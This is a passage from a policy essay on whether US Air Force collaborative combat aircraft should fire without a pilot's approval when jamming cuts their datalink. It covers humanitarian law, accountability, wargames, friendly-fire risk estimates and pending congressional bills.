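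A commander might say that jamming made cancellation impossible, and that the law requires only what is feasible. This is a serious defence if the jamming was a surprise, but a much weaker one if the commander expected it and wrote the advance authorisation to deal with it. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon can't by itself excuse omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a crewed fighter could have done the job with a pilot able to hold fire, the commander might have had to send one. That would give up some of the safety that CCA are supposed to provide for pilots, and since feasibility includes military considerations, the ICRC says only that the rules "may" require it.

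### Can a commander meet these duties in advance?

The ICRC accepts that approval given before contact is lost can cover a later attack, but only within strict limits. It holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they can only do so before it starts selecting targets. They must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, and allow for any changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC adds that advance instructions are not enough of a precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues.

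It is hard to say when an attack by a CCA starts. The ICRC's view is that it starts at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. It defines activation as the point when the weapon no longer needs a human to select and attack targets. If a CCA needs human approval while it has contact, and uses its advance authorisation only when contact fails, that point comes when the link breaks. The enemy's jamming then starts the attack, when nobody can reach the aircraft. The commander would have to make the legal judgement earlier, without knowing when the attack would begin.

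One precedent it cites is a 1907 agreement on naval mines that explode on contact, which required an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it. A ship making 15 knots covers about 28 km in that hour, while a jet at 300 metres a second covers the same distance in about 93 seconds. This suggests that an hour of authority after lost contact is far more permissive in the air than it was at sea, though the comparison isn't a legal argument.

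Jensen, a law professor, rejects the claim that people must make these judgements. He argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to do it, and that software may one day do it as well as people or better. He also points out that states disagree about whether the law requires human judgement in selecting targets. The British government, for example, told a 2019 UN meeting that human control comes from many safeguards throughout a weapon's life, not only from those in place when it selects and attacks a target.

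*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. This argument helps a commander who sends a CCA into an empty war zone, but not one who sends it into a busy airway. *Out of the loop* frames the issue as whether autonomous weapons comply with existing law, which balances military necessity against humanity and has never been meant to guarantee a fair fight.

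The ICRC is influential, but its position paper isn't binding, and the ICRC concedes that states disagree about what existing law requires. It is also campaigning for a new treaty, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), updated in March, still calls for binding rules as an urgent priority. So Jensen may be right that no settled rule requires a human to judge each target.

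For CCA, however, the disagreement makes only a limited difference. Jensen still requires someone or something to do the analysis properly, and he writes about what software may be able to do "in the future". Until tests show that CCA software can identify targets reliably, the commander has to do most of the analysis in advance under either view, which is manageable only if the area is small, the time short and the target description narrow.

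The commander also has to understand how the software behaves. The ICRC says it is like firing blind to use a weapon whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is especially worried about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour during an attack. The Air Force could avoid that problem by freezing the software before take-off. But a frozen program that learned its tactics in simulation may still make choices that its user can't explain.

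### Who is responsible for an error?

Department of Defense policy makes the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons, rather than the weapons themselves, responsible for using "appropriate care" and complying with the law of war. A second Lieber Institute commentary notes that the law of war manual similarly puts duties on those who "plan, authorize or make other decisions in conducting attacks". That wording could cover both the commander who set the conditions and the pilot who sent the CCA forward under them.

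Kendall's question of whom to blame is harder to answer if a CCA shoots down an airliner long after losing contact and everyone involved followed the plan. The ICRC says humans remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful, but its paper expressly leaves out the difficulties of holding them to account.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates, but the doctrine is of limited help for CCAs. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, divide it into four elements: a superior-subordinate relationship, what the commander "knew" or "should have known", a duty to prevent or repress, and causality. They were writing about cyber weapons, but the first element is also awkward for a CCA, because software can't be court-martialed and so isn't a subordinate in the ordinary sense. It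 seems more natural to judge the commander directly for approving the conditions.

It is still useful to ask what the commander should have known. If planners had warned of a 1 in 13 chance that a friendly jet with a dead transponder would enter the area, the commander could hardly call its arrival unforeseeable. The same would be true of an airliner if the order ignored civil transponders. Investigators would need the written order, the planners' estimate of the risk, and a log of the CCA's sensor readings when it fired. Because the link was down, the only copy of that log might be on the CCA, and it could be lost if the aircraft crashed at sea.

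Criminal punishment would be unlikely for an honest mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States later compensated the victims' families, but nobody stood trial. The crew had been looking at a particular contact, so investigators could ask what they saw and why they fired. If an airliner were shot down under an advance authorisation, no person would have looked at it first, and investigators would have to ask why somebody had thought, perhaps an hour earlier, that no airliner would come.

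## Whether the aircraft should ever fire without contact

A commander could accept that no person approved a shot and still argue that the CCA should take it. The dispute is about targets that no pilot has picked, regardless of whether the software applies conditions that somebody set an hour earlier or makes its own choice. A target that the pilot marked before the link failed is a much easier case, and Directive 3000.09 already lets a CCA attack it without special approval.

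### The case for shooting

The strongest case for unapproved fire has four premises:

1. Datalinks will fail often in a war with China.
2. A CCA that can't shoot is worth little once its link has failed.
3. China will jam the links precisely because a CCA needs approval to fire.
4. American pilots will die while their CCA wait for permission.

The parts of this argument come from different people. Metrick argued that communications will fail in places, and Kendall's warning about keeping a human in the loop supports the fourth premise. Hetherington found some use for fully autonomous aircraft but gave other kinds priority.

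A new chapter in the US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, comes closest to official support for firing without contact. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's prediction that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone.

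None of these people called for a CCA to fire without approval after losing contact with its pilot. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The four-premise argument is therefore a reconstruction, and the people most likely to support it might each reject part of it.

Links will probably fail often, but the length of each failure matters more than the number. A CCA that loses its link for ten seconds in every minute mostly fires a little late, while one that loses it for an hour loses every shot in that hour. Losey reports that Farmer's answer to broken communications was a more "decentralized" approach to some operations. That means trusting the pilot on the spot when the fighter is crewed, but it would mean trusting software in a cut-off CCA, so his advice doesn't automatically carry over.

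How much a force loses when its CCA can't fire depends partly on how many of its missiles they carry. An F-22 that loses contact with all its CCA loses the use of half the group's AIM-120s if it directs three CCA, and nearly three-quarters if it directs eight. A rule against firing without contact therefore weakens a force much more if most of its missiles are on uncrewed aircraft.

The third premise is partly right, because requiring approval does make jamming more rewarding. But jamming also hides the CCA's sensor picture from the pilot, so China would have a good reason to jam under any firing rule. A looser rule also creates a new incentive to jam. If a CCA that has lost contact fires at anything that doesn't answer an identification query, an enemy gains by jamming just as American jets are flying home, because the CCA might fire on them.

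An F-22 could come under attack while a CCA is in an ideal position to fire but can't receive the pilot's authorization because of jamming. Sometimes the pilot could fire the F-22's own missiles or turn away, but sometimes neither would work. The fourth premise, about pilots' lives, is therefore true of some engagements. How much weight it deserves depends on how common those engagements are compared with ones in which the silent aircraft the CCA would fire on is American.

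### What the wargames tested

Wargames ought to help with the second premise, because they can compare different forces in the same war. In a large Air Force wargame in autumn 2020, set in 2030, the Air Force's side repelled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Defense News' *A US Air Force war game shows what the service needs* (2021) credits drones that served as a "sensing grid", along with an advanced fighter and cargo planes dropping guided munitions. Drones in a sensing grid have to report what they see, so the success depended on working links.

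The Mitchell Institute, a think tank that belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, has run several wargames with CCA. In a July 2023 game, it asked operators and engineers from the Air Force and industry to win air superiority over China with a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Isegoria's *It will not be feasible to match China fighter for fighter* (2024) quotes the institute's finding that CCA could go in first to disrupt and suppress China's air defences. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, CCA worked well as sensors and decoys, and players preferred cheap, expendable types. The aircraft in the game cost from $2 million to $40 million each.

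The Mitchell Institute's *CCA Wargame Rollout Briefing* (2024) presents the American fighter and bomber fleets as too small to fight a war with China while carrying out their other duties. The game looks more like a search for good uses of CCA than a test of whether CCA are useful. The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025) describes a 2024 tabletop exercise in which three teams again used CCA to harass Chinese forces and overwhelm them with targets.

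Mitchell's most recent game, published in April 2026, simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035 with about 60 participants. One American team had the force that current plans would produce. The other had fewer fighters in total but more CCA, bombers and radar aircraft, plus the F-47. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports that the first team could not have stopped the invasion, the second might have, and neither could have sustained a long war.

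The game can't show how much the CCA contributed, because the second team had so many other advantages. It is relevant to the premise about pilots' lives, because the organisers judged that both teams would have lost more aircraft to missile attacks than to air combat. No firing rule for CCA would save a jet parked at Kadena. But parked jets don't usually have pilots in them, so the finding is weaker evidence about deaths than about aircraft losses.

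It is unclear whether the players in any of these games lost contact with a CCA. The 2026 players' answer to attacks on communications was the "organic kill chain", in which an aircraft finds and attacks its target with less help from distant sensors and networks. They expected bombers and F-47s to do this. The F-47 has a pilot, so part of their remedy was to put a person closer to the target.

A wargame could help answer this question by running the same battle twice, once with CCA that hold fire when jammed and once with CCA that shoot, and counting friendly losses as carefully as enemy ones. The published results don't include that comparison.

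### Friendly fire, with numbers

The risk of hitting a friend is the best military argument against unapproved fire, and it doesn't always win. Let p be the chance that an aircraft meeting the CCA's conditions is an enemy, B the benefit of shooting down an enemy, and C the cost of shooting down a friend. On average, firing is worthwhile only if

$p > C/(B + C)$

If a commander considers losing a friendly jet and its pilot ten times as bad as destroying an enemy jet is good, the probability that the target is an enemy has to exceed about 91 percent to justify firing.

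Each figure in the table is the chance that an aircraft meeting the conditions is an enemy. The table uses the invented traffic from the patrol-area example, in which four friendly jets cross the area each hour and one in 50 has a dead transponder. The last column also assumes that the radar check recognises 80 percent of Chinese fighters and mistakes one friendly jet in 20 for a Chinese fighter.

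| Enemy fighters entering | CCA fires at anything silent | Same rule, but jamming blocks half the identification replies | Same jamming, but the CCA also requires a radar match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 an hour | 99% | 83% | 99% |
| 1 an hour | 93% | 33% | 89% |
| 1 every five hours | 71% | 9% | 61% |

On the first nights of a war, when enemy fighters are crossing the strait in large numbers, even a crude rule passes the 91 percent test if identification replies get through. But every version of the rule fails once the enemy has mostly stopped flying. No one can tell a CCA without contact that the situation has changed, and its own sensors detect only a small part of what is happening.

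A supporter can fairly object to the factor of ten. If the enemy is about to kill an American pilot, destroying it does about as much good as destroying a friend would do harm, and the threshold falls to 50 percent. But the CCA then has to judge the target's intentions as well as its identity.

Commanders could also close the area to friendly aircraft. This would help a lot, though a damaged jet may have to cross it to take the shortest way home. American pilots would also lose the use of that airspace, and they might avoid more airspace than the order requires. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, quotes the president of an autonomy company as saying of operators, "They just don't trust the systems". Neither CCA prototype had flown then, and trust may have grown since. Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute,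 supports CCA but wants pilots to have "assured control" of them.

### Other objections, and the replies

A mistaken shot could also start a war. In a crisis, when both sides' aircraft are flying close together and nobody has fired, Chinese jamming might be only a nuisance. But if a CCA could shoot after losing contact, that jamming could lead to the first casualty. A supporter would reply that commanders would allow unapproved fire only after the war had begun, when one wrong shot would matter little, and could cite the 2026 game, in which the stronger team had enough aircraft to attack deep into China.

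That reply works for the middle of a large war. It is weaker at the beginning, when commanders may disagree about whether the war has started, and at the end, because a cut-off CCA can't receive a ceasefire order. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns more broadly of "uncontrolled escalation" as adversaries build their own autonomous systems, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This could happen, for example, if both sides' aircraft keep fighting after both governments want to stop.

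A software flaw can also affect many shots at once. Suppose pilots approve 100 shots, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. On average one shot is wrong, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 300. Now suppose 100 CCA shots depend on the same program, and there is a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw makes all of them wrong. The average is still one, but the chance of five or more wrong shots rises to 1 in 100, and in that case all 100 are wrong.

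People can make the same mistake too, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Software has an advantage over people because engineers who find a flaw can correct it across the fleet. But the correction can't reach a CCA that is already out of contact until it reconnects or lands. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, written after the October 2026 flight, lists performance under electronic interference and interrupted communications among the things the Air Force still has to test.

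If CCA follow a predictable rule for firing without contact, China could learn it by sending decoys toward jammed CCA and watching which ones draw fire. Decoys fool pilots too, and wasting some missiles on decoys is tolerable. It would be far worse if China used what it learned to make a CCA shoot at an American jet, for example by blocking that jet's identification replies. Changing the rule every few hours would make it harder to learn, but would also create more chances for someone to write a bad rule.

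Critics also argue that nobody would answer for a wrong shot. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says that "The commander remains accountable" and that a machine can't be. A supporter of unapproved fire can accept both statements and reply that a commander who signs a written order for a particular area and hour may be even easier to hold responsible than a pilot who had ten seconds to decide. This reply works if commanders sign narrow orders. If a CCA chooses its own targets, the order explains why the aircraft was there but not why it picked that target.

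Hinds also calls it a "moral red line" for an algorithm to determine life-and-death decisions, whatever the technology can do. A supporter who thinks only outcomes matter will ask whether she would keep that line even if more people died as a result, and evidently she would. No test result, wargame or calculation can settle that disagreement.

### Would China hold back?

Kendall expected adversaries to put looser ethical limits on their systems and to loosen them further as the fighting got harder, according to Breaking Defense. He may be right, but a hard fight would also put pressure on the Air Force to loosen its own limits.

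China is developing uncrewed combat aircraft of its own. It showed a design for an uncrewed wingman, the FH-97A, at the Zhuhai air show in 2022, and drove several types of uncrewed combat jet through Beijing in a military parade in September 2025. The parade showed what the jets look like, but not who, if anyone, has to approve their shots.

Chinese diplomats have sounded more accommodating than Kendall's prediction suggests. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, China was among the states that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol on autonomous weapons, while Russia led the opposition, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but was reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

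China's openness may constrain it little. Its 2018 position paper for the same talks said that one feature of an autonomous weapon is that it cannot be stopped once started. A Chinese uncrewed fighter that could be shut down remotely would not fit that description, but it is unclear whether it would fit if jamming blocked the shutdown command.

KPBS reports that the Geneva talks ended with an agreement to spend two years discussing rules that may not be binding. Washington had proposed spending five years on nonbinding guidelines. A treaty is therefore unlikely to bind either air force before the end of 2028, and the U.S. Air Force plans to have more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade.

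Even if China lets its aircraft fire without contact, it doesn't follow that the United States should. Chinese software would have the same trouble telling friendly forces from enemy forces. Copying the rule makes sense only if it destroys enough enemy forces to justify the friendly forces it kills, which is the calculation in the table.

### What a cut-off CCA can do without shooting

A CCA that holds fire can still be useful as a decoy, a jammer or a sensor. A decoy needs no link. A jammer needs little more than a list of frequencies and times, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some jamming of equipment from senior review. A sensor that can't report is nearly useless until contact returns, unless only the CCA's receiver is jammed and its transmissions still reach the pilot. In the likely geometry near Taiwan, jamming blocks those transmissions before it blocks the pilot's orders, so the sensor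 role may be the first one lost.

A CCA would also be an expensive decoy, because at about $30 million it costs as much as fifteen of the cheapest drones in Mitchell's 2023 game. If the Air Force mainly wants decoys, it should buy the cheap drones. The first CCA are primarily missile carriers, and the Air Force may not have bought the equipment they would need to work as jammers.

CCA used as decoys work better if the enemy can't be sure they are harmless. Pilots could approve targets for some CCA before the link is likely to fail, and give the others no permission to fire. A Chinese pilot who can't tell them apart would have to treat every jammed CCA as armed. This would keep much of the deterrent effect of letting CCA fire without approval, while limiting their fire to targets a person has picked.

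Supporters could also ask for a narrow exception that lets a cut-off CCA attack the aircraft jamming it, since a jammer's transmissions reveal it. This would directly reduce the reward for jamming. The exception would still need limits, because the US Navy's EA-18G is also a jamming aircraft, and Pentagon reviewers would probably treat a standing order to attack any jammer as autonomous.

### How the rule could change in wartime

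The Air Force could loosen its practice without withdrawing its public promise. The easiest way is to broaden the conditions set in advance, because Gen. White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" covers broad conditions as well as narrow ones.

| Change | Who could make it | What Congress would probably see | What the public would probably see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider advance conditions | Commanders and pilots, within what the Pentagon has approved for the aircraft | Nothing, unless members ask or somebody briefs them | Nothing |
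| A new order on lost-link settings | Commanders in the Pacific, if the approved software already offers the setting | The same | Nothing |
| A software update | The Air Force and its software vendor, after testing | Perhaps a test report | Very little |
| A waiver of senior review | The deputy secretary of defense | A report, possibly after the shots | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| A rewritten Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders | The text | The text, if they publish it |

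An officer who widened the conditions from a chosen target to a type of target without approval would be breaking the directive. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because an approved shot and an unapproved one would look the same to them.

Software updates leave more of a record inside the Pentagon. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, a person has to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That should make it harder for a coding assistant to remove a weapons check by accident, but it wouldn't stop officials who want the check removed.

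The Pentagon has already shown how it might speed up approvals. A memorandum on weapons against small drones, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk. It allows interim approvals and generally gives lawyers ten days for their reviews. It applies only to those weapons and leaves the rules for using them unchanged, but a similar memorandum for CCA could shorten the review of a looser lost-link mode without invoking the waiver.

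A new organisation may also gain a say in the decision. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, an office to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. C4ISRNet's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as a response to slow weapons buying. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the work. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create the command himself but would have to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Congress would therefore hear about the command, but not necessarily about a CCA setting that the command had pushed for.

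Congress does have a right to some information. A 2024 law, amended in 2025, requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and Rep. Ilhan Omar has proposed adding an assessment of how officials review these weapons, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*. Members can also question the companies directly, but President Trump has told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House on such requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Officials would therefore know what members were asking before the companies answered.

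Suppliers are a weak check on autonomous firing. The AI company Anthropic, which isn't among the six CCA software vendors, wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Hegseth insisted the military be allowed any lawful use and sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, but C4ISRNet reports that an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting. A vendor hoping to sell CCA software would hesitate to make the same demand.

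### The bills in Congress

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House want a firmer rule. In July 2026 they introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) says the bill aims to ensure that humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaigners' letter cited Vice President Vance's call for human control over life-and-death decisions, and its signers included a former Army general counsel and a former Pentagon AI policy director.

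A law on the "final decision" would probably rule out letting a CCA choose its targets freely. Its effect on a one-hour approval for an area would depend on the definitions, since a commander could claim to have made the final decision by signing the order. Sen. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* takes another approach and would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Including semi-autonomous weapons would be useful for CCA, because the Air Force calls them semi-autonomous.

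The proposal most likely to become law is in the Senate's annual defence bill. It would bar lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That wording is nearly the same as the directive's and leaves the same room for interpretation. More usefully for investigators, the bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would create a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. It would rely on the Pentagon's director of operational testing to check reliability, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

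A U.S. Senate bill is unusual in addressing jamming. It calls for fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control when autonomous systems are degraded, jammed, spoofed". That makes sense for a weapon with its crew nearby, but a CCA's pilot would need the same link that the enemy has jammed. The designers could therefore comply only by adding a second link or making the aircraft hold fire. The bill also asks for this only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the Air Force could argue that neither remedy was practicable in a war.

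Small Wars Journal describes a provision by Sen. Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law and block the removal of humans from the "kill chain". The claim about the kill chain is overstated, because the directive has never required a human in the loop. Putting it into law would stop the Pentagon from weakening the directive's senior review on its own, but a CCA that passed the review could still fire without contact.

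The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It calls for new guidelines on AI that influences the use of force, including software that recommends an engagement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines could cover a CCA that requests its pilot's permission to fire.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. By mid-November, staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass a compromise before January 3, 2027, both bills expire and Congress starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Jack Reed, who helped write the Senate's text on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the text has a good chance of coming back.
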